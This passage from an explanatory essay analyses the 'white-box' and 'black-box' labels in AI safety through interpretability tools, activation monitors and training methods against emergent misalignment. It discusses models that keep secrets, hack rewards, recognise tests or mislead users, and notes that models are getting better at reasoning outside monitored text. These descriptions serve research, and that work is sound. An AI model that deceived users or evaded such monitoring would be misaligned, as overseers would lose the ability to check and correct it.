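where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no named concept. Extra terms in the loss tie each concept's activity to the marked text and discourage the residual from taking over.

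Suppose a medical chatbot built this way gives "No" a score of 1.3. The concept "maintaining an assessment" contributes 1.2, "politeness" contributes −0.3 and the residual contributes 0.4. Suppressing the first concept lowers the score to 0.1, and suppressing both leaves 0.4. The developer can calculate these changes without running the model again. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that ordinary models lack this guarantee, since changing two internal directions together may not produce the sum of their separate effects.

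The paper lists five conditions that a model has to meet before it counts as inherently interpretable:

| Condition | What has to be true | What is meant to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The named variable takes part in computing the output | The concept module lies on the path to the output |
| Agreement | The stated contribution predicts the effect of changing the variable | The contributions add up to the score |
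| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | The model trains on text with missing words, and concept edits stay within a normal range |
| Interpretation | The description is true of the variable | Marked training text and a loss that uses it |
| Coverage | Named variables account for enough of the prediction | Penalties on the residual |

The first three conditions would still hold if the prankster swapped the names "politeness" and "maintaining an assessment". The contributions would still be 1.2 and −0.3 and would still predict the effect of every edit. Only the fourth condition concerns whether the names are right, and architecture can't guarantee that. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be exactly correct even though its name describes only part of what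 it represents.

Concept names matter because operators use them to choose what to change. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) starts from a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. The operator looks up which concepts drove the output, traces the output to similar training documents, and suppresses those concepts while the model writes. If the names were wrong, she would suppress something else, so the method is white-box by the strict criterion.

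Building the model this way reduced performance less than many researchers would have expected. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments spanning a thousandfold range of compute, the concept module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as compute increased, and the concepts matched their human labels more closely.

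In a critical post on an alignment forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the poster describes the design as roughly an ordinary diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its last layer. The poster worries that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the last step, where the concepts' contributions are part of the score. The objection applies better to earlier steps, where the main network could compute a decision to mislead a patient, then express it through "reassurance" and "medical advice", both correctly named. The guarantee from Madsen and colleagues covers particular questions about an output, and they say explicitly that it doesn't make the whole model understandable.

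### Activation oracles

All the methods so far either need no description of the internals or need one attached to a particular part, such as a feature or a concept. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that is harder to classify. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. People can read the answers, but nobody knows how the oracle arrived at them.

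The investigator first runs the model she is studying and records its activations. She then writes a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive in sentiment, with a row of placeholder question marks in front of it. At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds one recorded vector v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so that recordings from different layers have a similar strength. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), the oracle continues with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

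Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions concerned the instructions a model had received, others asked for a yes or no about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded ones. The oracles then did well compared with older tools when used on models that had learned to keep secrets. They call the approach "black-box interpretability" because an oracle gives answers without exposing the mechanism behind them.

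Oracles still count as white-box under the test of dependence. Suppose an oracle reports that the chatbot believes the patient is exaggerating, and a developer retrains the chatbot because of that report. She has relied on a claim about what some activations mean, and her repair will fail if the claim is false. The oracle itself can fairly be called black-box. A stricter criterion, which required a person to understand how the oracle reads activations, would exclude oracles from the white-box category, but it would also exclude labels that a language model wrote for sparse-autoencoder features.

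The more serious problem is knowing whether the answers are right. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied the method that activation oracles extend, asking for facts such as a country's currency. A trained reader given activations from Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same language model given only the original text. With another model, Ministral, the text-only version did better, by 68% to 61%.

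These tests can't show that the reader's answers contain information about the model under study, because the reader could recover the original text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues then set up cases where the two models' knowledge differed. When the reader had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the reader's answers tended to reflect that knowledge.

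Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the trained model only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so a right answer had to come from the activations or from luck. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracles therefore read some information that wasn't in the text, but they missed most of it, even though the open models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

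Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles are often wrong and answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence some oracles state does not reflect a signal of uncertainty in their own activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from secret-keeping models can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts, though one might expect it to make them specialists.

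### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

Anthropic researchers have tried to build a check into the training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns activations h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

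|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt version. The descriptions eventually carried enough information to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

That constrains the text but doesn't make it true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't even require z to be readable, so the two models could in principle converge on a code that people can't read. The team keeps the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king whom the passage never mentions, though the general theme is usually right.

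One experiment tested whether a description of a model's activations was related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. So the description captured something the model was using, though imperfectly.

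They also used a description in a way that depends much less on its being correct. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. If the description had been wrong, they would have found nothing and lost some time.

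### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from seeking the kind of understanding that Soares thought necessary. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's main aim had been to explain networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

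Lindsey gives some reasons for the hurry. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Anthropic also has to explain real incidents, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress.

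Lindsey describes white-box monitoring as inspecting a model's activations directly, which is the representation criterion. Under the strict criterion, a monitor that only raises an alarm is black-box, but an investigator who relies on a translated thought to explain an incident uses a white-box method.

### Understood by whom, and when?

An obvious objection to the strict criterion is that whether a method counts as white-box depends on the observer and the date. Madsen and colleagues count something as a concept if a domain expert could recognise it, so a feature for an obscure kind of heart rhythm might be interpretable to a cardiologist but not to anyone at the company that trained the chatbot. In 2024, few researchers would have trusted a label on a single neuron. If Goodfire's estimate holds up, many such labels are now fairly reliable, although the neurons are still the same kind of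 object.

This objection partly confuses whether a method depends on a label with how much reason anyone has to trust that label. Only the reason for trust changes as researchers learn more. An edit to the "God" feature relied on its label in 2023, when the label looked right, and still relied on it after the label turned out to be too simple. The dependence on the observer is harder to remove, because "human-understandable" has to mean understandable to someone.

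This may be an advantage for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which "we can tell" what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That definition is also deliberately relative to an observer and a date. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the chatbot needs to know whether someone can explain its advice now, and an explanation in the weights that nobody has found would be of little help.

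The drawback is that an account of one model may not apply to the next. AISI expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. In 2023, Soares argued more generally that the first theory of how an AI thinks will probably fail in some way when the AI becomes much more capable, as Newton's mechanics failed at high energies, and that people may not get a chance to correct the theory.

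## The case for dropping the two words

Ordinary fine-tuning is white-box by the access and optimisation criteria but black-box by the representation and interpretability criteria. People could argue about which criterion is right, or they could stop using the two words.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, asked everyone to "taboo" the words "white-box" and "black-box", meaning that they should make their points without them. He had argued with Belrose about the terms a couple of months earlier, and Charles Foster, who joined in on Twitter, had convinced him that different fields use them differently. Byrnes offered two facts to replace the terms and hoped all sides could accept them.

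The first is about explanation. Suppose a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, and someone asks why it didn't answer "banana". Byrnes thinks a satisfying, intuitive answer might take him decades of work. Most engineered things are different. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. The people who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, can often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. (He allows for exceptions, such as drugs that work although nobody knows how.)

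The second fact is that anyone who trains a language model can look at any of its billions of weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do this to an animal. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for researchers to measure and manipulate them all in real time, and if they could, they still couldn't run gradient descent on its brain.

The first fact is a reason to call a language model a black box if "white" means understood, and the second is a reason to call it a white box if "white" means that people can read the parts and compute how to change them. Both facts can be true, so Byrnes and Belrose could agree on everything they know about language models and still disagree about which word to use.

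The two senses differ less often for other systems. Linux programmers can read and change all of the code and can usually explain what it does, while neuroscientists can do neither with a whole mouse brain. But the senses can also differ for simpler systems. A sealed box might have many knobs on the outside that change its behaviour, but nobody would call it transparent. A mechanical thermostat with a broken dial can do only one thing, but most people could understand it after a short explanation.

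Dropping the words also exposes missing steps in arguments. "AIs are white boxes, so they are easy to control" becomes "developers can run gradient descent on every weight, so AIs are easy to control". The writer then has to explain why precise updates on training examples should produce good behaviour elsewhere, which the critics doubted. "AIs are black boxes, so nobody can control them" becomes "explaining one output might take decades, so nobody can control AIs". This follows only if control requires explanation, which Belrose rejects. Byrnes thinks neither fact is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, though either could be part of a larger argument.

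### Whether everyone accepts the facts

The comments under Byrnes's post suggest that the second fact is uncontroversial. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of Pope and Belrose's essay, lists "white box access" first among the advantages people have with neural networks but not with humans.

Commenters were less receptive to the first fact. Kaj Sotala guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, as long as developers didn't keep switching to architectures with entirely different mechanisms. He would accept only a weaker claim, such as a 10% chance that an answer takes decades. tailcalled suggested looking for the explanation in the training data. If the data contains many examples that push the model towards "apple", and someone can sensibly explain where they came from, tailcalled would count that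 as basically a success.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. When Anthropic researchers traced a Claude model's unexpected Russian replies to half-translated training examples, they got roughly the kind of answer that tailcalled had in mind, and they did not need decades to get it. But complete explanations still look distant. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped pursuing them. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

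So Byrnes's first fact is probably too strong for some individual outputs and about right for a full account of a model. People can also disagree about when an answer is "satisfying". Dropping the two words wouldn't settle that disagreement, but researchers could make progress on it by comparing explanations.

Belrose did not adopt the proposal. In her reply to Byrnes, she wrote that her arguments hold in a wide range of scenarios as long as developers use "some kind of white-box optimization". Replacing "white-box" with "gradient-based" here would lose very little meaning and would make clear that evolution strategies don't count.

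### How Arb Research sorted the field

Belrose used the word in an argument, where she could explain what she meant. A heading leaves less room to explain. Arb Research used both terms as headings in its 2025 review, which organises about 800 links to work on AI safety. The previous edition had divided the field into "control" and "understanding".

Arb Research gives only brief reasons for the new grouping. In a note beside the black-box heading, it describes the section as being about understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models. Beside the white-box heading, it writes "i.e. Interpretability" and warns that the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

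The strangest placement is still inference-time steering under black-box safety. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety specifies that such steering works "without touching weights", but changing only the activations is about as white-box as a method can be by the representation criterion.

Arb Research doesn't explain this choice, but the reason may be in the tags the review gives each entry for its general approach. Steering is tagged "engineering", which the review defines as iterating over outputs. Its entry also gives the same argument for why the work might help as the entry on the labs' main training methods. The entry on pragmatic interpretability, which puts steering under white-box safety, is tagged "cognitive", for work on understanding algorithms. So steering a model to get better answers probably belongs in the first section, and steering it to learn how it works belongs in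 the second.

That distinction is sensible, but it concerns the researcher's aim, and none of the four criteria involves aims. A researcher could add the same vector to the same layer either to improve the medical chatbot's replies or to test a theory about them.

The review doesn't follow this rule consistently either. Its white-box section has a separate entry on "activation engineering", which it describes as modifying activations to steer outputs towards desired behaviours. Judging by its title, one of the four papers listed under inference-time steering uses arithmetic on weights, although the entry is about methods that don't change them.

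Unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, is also hard to classify. Arb Research calls it "a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches" but files it under black-box safety, then sorts the unlearning papers into "mostly black-box", "mostly white-box" and a few other groups. The review files all lie detectors under white-box safety, although it says that researchers build both white-box and black-box ones.

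Treating these placements as a considered theory would be unfair, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and deliberately let the same work appear in several places. The review also contains plain mistakes. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), commented that one section listed papers under made-up titles. But most people who use the two words do so quickly, and the review shows what can happen when well-informed people do that with several hundred papers.

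Other authors classify methods without using "white-box" and "black-box". In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that modify a model's inputs, fine-tune the model, or manipulate its internal representations directly. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* makes the same division into inputs, weights and activations. Prompting, fine-tuning and steering each have one obvious place in this scheme, though a steering vector saved as a bias would still be hard to classify.

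*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* groups research by its purpose. It puts RLHF under value learning, because RLHF teaches a model objectives that match what people want, and has a separate heading for supervising models when people can't easily evaluate the models' output directly. A reader learns little from these headings about what a method does to a model, but the headings don't suggest an answer that might be wrong.

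### Two reasons to keep them

Rules and contracts need short names for kinds of access, because a regulator could hardly repeat "weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune" in every clause. The names Casper and colleagues use are easy to remember.

This is a good reason to keep "white-box access" as a defined term. It needs a definition because published schemes put the same item in different tiers, but once a contract contains that definition, the parties can use the short name safely. Sam Marks's phrase is fairly clear even without a definition, since the noun "access" shows which sense he means. These points don't apply to "white-box method", because the noun "method" could fit any of the four criteria.

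The other reason is that a rough label can guide a reader. A reader facing 800 links needs headings, and one looking for research on the inner workings of models will find most of it under "white-box safety". If she looks for steering in the wrong section, she loses only a minute. But Arb Research could have called the section "Interpretability", which would have guided her better.

Rough labels do more harm when people draw conclusions from them. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time staff work on the labs' main training methods, and it lists them under black-box safety. Somebody could cite that figure to argue that the field neglects the insides of models. But under the optimisation criterion, most of those people's work would count as white-box, and the figure would no longer support the argument.

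### Four questions to ask about a method

Someone who drops the words still has to say something in their place. Each of the four criteria can become a question:

1. What access does the method need, and who has to have it?
2. How does someone compute the change or the finding?
3. What does the method read, and what does it alter?
4. What has to be true about the meaning of the model's internals for the method to work?

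The answers can be a matter of degree. The answer to the fourth question, in particular, can fall anywhere between "nothing" and a full account of the model. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* suggests that researchers might detect deception without understanding a model's low-level circuits. They would still need to be right that the pattern they found tracks deception.

In plain supervised fine-tuning, for example, a developer writes 1,000 conversations in which the medical chatbot politely sticks to a sound assessment, then trains all of the chatbot's weights on them.

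The machine that runs the training needs read and write access to every weight, and it must be able to compute activations and gradients. The developer who writes the conversations doesn't need to see any of these.

*Computation.* The software differentiates the loss on the wanted replies with respect to every weight, and takes many small steps that should reduce it.

The method reads the conversations, the weights and the activations, but uses the activations only to compute the loss and the gradient. It alters the weights. This changes the activations in later conversations, but nobody has chosen the direction of that change.

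The developer's method doesn't depend on any assumption about what a weight or activation represents, as Pope pointed out under *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*. She does rely on other assumptions, such as that her 1,000 assessments are medically sound and that the chatbot will generalise from them as she hopes, but she can test those by talking to it.

Small changes to the procedure change the answers:

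| Change to the procedure | New answer |
|---|---|
| A customer orders the same training through a provider's interface | Access: the customer only has to upload examples and query the result |
| The software uses evolution strategies | Computation: it scores randomly altered copies and never differentiates |
| The software trains a steering vector on the same conversations | What it alters: activations at one layer, while the original weights stay fixed |
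| The developer first discards conversations that activate a feature labelled "rudeness" | Meaning: the label has to be right, or she discards the wrong conversations |

The questions are not completely independent. Evolution strategies also remove the need for gradients, which changes part of the answer about access. The developer can't rely on the meaning of the "rudeness" feature without reading its activations, so the last change affects both the third and fourth answers.

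The third answer also explains why Nakajima and colleagues, who look at the weights, disagree about fine-tuning with Barez and colleagues, who look at the activations. With the full answer, a reader can see that both descriptions fit the same procedure.

Four answers are too long for a heading, but they could go under one. Arb Research already tags its entries with a general approach and how difficult the authors expect alignment to be, so it could add four more tags. Filling them in would take longer than choosing between two words, and for an entry as broad as unlearning, someone would have to fill them in for each paper.

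## Methods that fall on both sides

Several alignment methods train a model's weights by gradient descent, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but use activations to decide what the training should teach. Others have the same goal but use only text. A method's name is little help in answering the four questions about it, so this section first describes how the methods work.

### Training with a loss on activations

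A developer can add a term to the fine-tuning loss that depends directly on the activations, and let gradient descent reduce the sum.

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, use such a term to stop a model from writing harmful text. The software runs both the original model and the model in training on the same harmful replies, and records their activations h and h′. It then penalises

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

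where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A second term penalises changes to the activations on harmless text. If h is (3, 4), the penalty falls from 1 to 0 as h′ turns from (3, 4) to (4, −3), and (−4, 3) would do just as well. Nobody has to know what (3, 4) represents.

Latent adversarial training, from about the same time, trains a model to behave well despite a small shift δ in its activations h, chosen to make it behave as badly as possible. Training alternates between changing δ, within a size limit, to raise the loss L(h + δ) and changing the weights to lower it. The shifted activations are usually ones that no prompt could produce exactly. Researchers hope the model will also behave well on prompts that nobody anticipated.

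Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a more selective penalty against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They compared the sparse-autoencoder features of a normal Llama model with those of a misaligned copy and picked out the features that differed most. They kept one of these features only if steering with it could both make the normal model misbehave and make the misaligned copy behave better.

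Finally, they fine-tuned the normal model with an extra penalty for each listed feature,

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's strength in the model being trained and z₀ its strength in a frozen copy of the original. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25λ, and a fall to 1.5 costs nothing. (Features that weaken with misalignment get the mirror image.) The list came from steering tests, so shuffling the features' labels would not change it. BLOCK-EM is therefore black-box by the interpretability criterion, despite its reliance on a tool from interpretability research.

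The penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six training domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The test was demanding because the model had to learn a bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, without becoming worse elsewhere. But the misalignment came back when training went on for much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that it had shifted to other features or layers, which the penalty did not cover.

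### Removing a direction while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout training and stops afterwards. The subtraction is the same as in ordinary steering, but the weights adapt to working without those directions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a similar method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking.

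Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. But the fine-tuned model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. This makes the result much less impressive, because a developer could also avoid the misaligned answers by skipping fine-tuning.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Inoculation Adapters* by pairing a trait to learn with a trait to avoid. In one of their nine setups, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn the French but not the recklessness. Concept ablation did worse on average than the best of the other methods they tried.

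Nadaf also applied the same projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations, and it had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%). A finished steering vector and a change of bias can be the same intervention, but during training, blocking a direction in the activations can have very different results from blocking it in the gradients. This evidence comes from one model.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, does work on the updates. It gives each training example a mask that says which weights the example may change:

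w ← w − η · mask · ∂L/∂w.

If the gradient for two weights is (0.4, −0.2) and the mask is (1, 0), only the first weight changes. A developer could use such masks to confine the updates from all examples about dangerous chemistry to one block of weights, then delete the block later. She doesn't have to discover what the block does, because she assigned its role in advance. The result is rather like Wiener's white box, which is built to a plan. But if the model also stored some of the chemistry elsewhere, deleting the block will leave it there.

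### Supplying a trait so that training doesn't teach it

Chen and colleagues introduced *preventative steering* in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are average-difference steering vectors for character traits. To keep a model from becoming evil when it trains on evil examples, the developer steers it *towards* evil during training by adding ε times the evil vector at one layer, and removes the vector afterwards.

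A model with a single weight shows why this can work. Let θ be the chatbot's own tendency to give in to patients, starting at 0, and suppose a tendency of 1 would fit the training replies best. Steering adds ε, so the loss is ½(θ + ε − 1)².

| Steering ε | Loss before training | First push on θ | θ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

With ε = 1, the vector already accounts for the examples, so training leaves the weight unchanged. With ε = 2, the vector overshoots, so training moves the weight in the opposite direction, and the chatbot is firmer than it was before training once the vector is removed.

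Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The loss on evil examples was lowest at a strength of 0.75, close to where the push along the persona vector changed direction. They mostly used a strength of 2, well past that point. After training with steering, the model's activations were further from evil than before training, while training without steering moved them towards it.

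The steered model still scored 33 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92 without steering, so it must have learned much of the trait in other ways. In a separate experiment without steering, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the persona vector, which made almost no difference to the score (89.6 against 90.0). Forcing that part to always push the model away from evil lowered the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if this continued for long.

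The method also suppresses behaviours it isn't meant to target. When the evil examples were all in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99% of its text in capitals, while one trained at strength 2 wrote only 51%. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on safety by training the same Qwen model on made-up facts while steering it towards hallucination. At a strength of 3, hallucination was still at 77%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded had fallen from 72% to 4%. The vector labelled "hallucination" therefore affected refusals more than it affected hallucination.

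That side effect was welcome, and it may largely have restored refusals that the training data alone had weakened. In a Llama model, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and lowered it on another.

### Rewards as a tilt

Goodfire researchers have tried to fit several of these methods into one theory. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training on rewards. Developers usually want a high average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

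Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets how much distance costs. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*. So the ideal trained model is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt.

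If the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts, the tilt is a product of factors. Suppose the medical chatbot's raters reward firmness, which is intended, and flattery, which isn't. If β = 1 and the reward is log 3 for firmness and log 2 for flattery, firm replies become three times as likely relative to the rest, and flattering ones twice as likely.

| Reply | Before training | Trained on the full reward | Trained without the flattery term |
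|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, plain | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Firm, flattering | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Gives in, plain | 25% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Gives in, flattering | 25% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

Firmness reaches 75% either way, but flattery rises to 67% only if its term stays in. The theory describes four ways of taking it out:

- *Data filtering* drops training examples, or individual words in them, that score high for flattery. If flattering replies are then no more likely than plain ones to be the preferred ones, the factor of 2 is gone from the data.
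- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction such as "Flatter the patient" during training and leaves it out afterwards. If the instruction already makes flattery twice as likely, the weights only have to learn the factor of 3.
- *Activation steering* produces the same doubling with a flattery vector in place of the instruction. Preventative steering is one version of this.
- *Reward shaping* subtracts a flattery score s(y) from the reward, giving r(y) − λ · s(y). With a score of log 2 for flattering replies, λ = 1 cancels the term, and λ = 2 makes training work against flattery.

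Inoculation prompting acts only on text. Filtering can also act only on text if a word search produces the score, but it can use a probe instead. Steering needs a direction in the activations. Reward shaping can use any score, and in these experiments the scores came from probes, steering directions and sparse-autoencoder features. So under the representation criterion, one developer's data filtering may be white-box and another's black-box.

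### Five planted traits

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B: mentioning goblins everywhere, performative cheerfulness, refusing to take sides, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the replies to about 5% of the prompts in the supervised training data. They also replaced the replies to about 5% of the prompts in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so that the preferred reply showed the trait and the rejected one didn't.

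They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair, with reward shaping, is

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, Δ measures how far training has already raised the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the trait scores of the two replies. The pair pulls on the model with a force proportional to 1 minus the value of σ. At the start, when Δ is 0, that is 0.5 if both replies score the same, and 0.12 if the shaping term is 2. A pair in which the preferred reply stands out for its goblins therefore teaches the model much less.

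The poisoned model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for the four broader traits, which makes sense, since a word filter can remove "goblin" more easily than a refusal to take sides.

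One measurement suggests why a direction can be useful for reward shaping, which only needs it to detect a trait, even when it steers the model poorly. Each trait's direction detected the trait almost perfectly in new text. Steering with the same directions scored from 1.58 out of 2 for overconfidence down to 0.20 for refusing to take sides, on a scale that also counts fluency and following the instruction.

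Planted traits are a fairly easy test because the researchers know what to look for and can build a clean direction for it. The same team also looked for unwanted lessons in the original Dolci data by comparing sparse-autoencoder features in preferred and rejected replies. Their predictions of how groups of features would change in training matched the real changes well (R² = 0.9). Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one group of examples in which the preferred reply complies with a harmful request because the user presents it as fiction.

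The prediction would still work if someone shuffled the groups' labels, but choosing which lesson to block would not, because a person makes that choice after reading a group's label and some examples. To that extent, the audit is white-box by the interpretability criterion.

The four methods' results differed more on these real problems. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping was fairly consistent in making models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting from this experiment because it gave no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred replies weakened the refusal direction itself, as if the model had learned to compensate for the vector. Steering the rejected replies worked better.

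The theory assumes concepts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Training against bold text also reduced emoji and tables, though less so when the score came from a sparse autoencoder. Some behaviours were too specific to remove cleanly. For example, training on Dolci leads models to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, and Goodfire could not fully prevent this. Of four such behaviours, only inventing links to sensitive resources fell by a statistically significant amount.

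### What a prompt can and can't inoculate

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) places the method under black-box safety, which fits the representation criterion. The method is also practical because researchers can use it without seeing weights or activations, as they have through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Anthropic has also used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

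According to earlier work that Riché and colleagues cite, telling the model in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment that follows from reward hacking by 75–90%. This seems to protect only partially against the reward hacking itself.

Grant and colleagues directly compared prompts with steering vectors. Prompts asking for evil lowered the average loss on evil examples from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if the prompt accounts for some of what the examples contain. Steering at strength 2 raised it to 3.97. The two methods prevented the trait about equally well in a fresh model, with scores of 32 and 33. But in a model that was already evil, steering lowered the score by 61 points relative to undefended training, while the prompts lowered it by less than one. (A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than three alternating prompts in milder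 cases.) The one-weight model suggests that steering did better because it can overshoot and push a trait back down, while a prompt mostly removes the pressure to learn more of it.

The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the model may keep the trait and show it when a prompt triggers it. If a model learns "be evil when the prompt mentions evil", it will pass tests that use ordinary prompts. Riché and colleagues found that several kinds of harmless prompt could bring the behaviour back, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a fixed training prompt can also make wanted traits depend on features of the prompt. It recommends leaving the instruction off a clean subset of the examples.

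A prompt also can't supply a trait that the model refuses to show or doesn't have. Riché and colleagues trained a LoRA on examples of the bad trait alone, froze it, and kept it attached while they trained a second LoRA on the task. They then removed the first LoRA. This worked for hate speech and for an unfamiliar cipher, where prompts failed, and they found no new triggers with the basic version. It also suppressed more of the traits they wanted to keep, and the uncertainty across their nine setups was too large to say how much better it is overall.

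This *inoculation adapter* supplies the trait through weights, preventative steering through activations, and inoculation prompting through text. The developer's reasoning is nearly the same in all three cases, so the representation criterion separates similar methods here.

### Satisfying the probe

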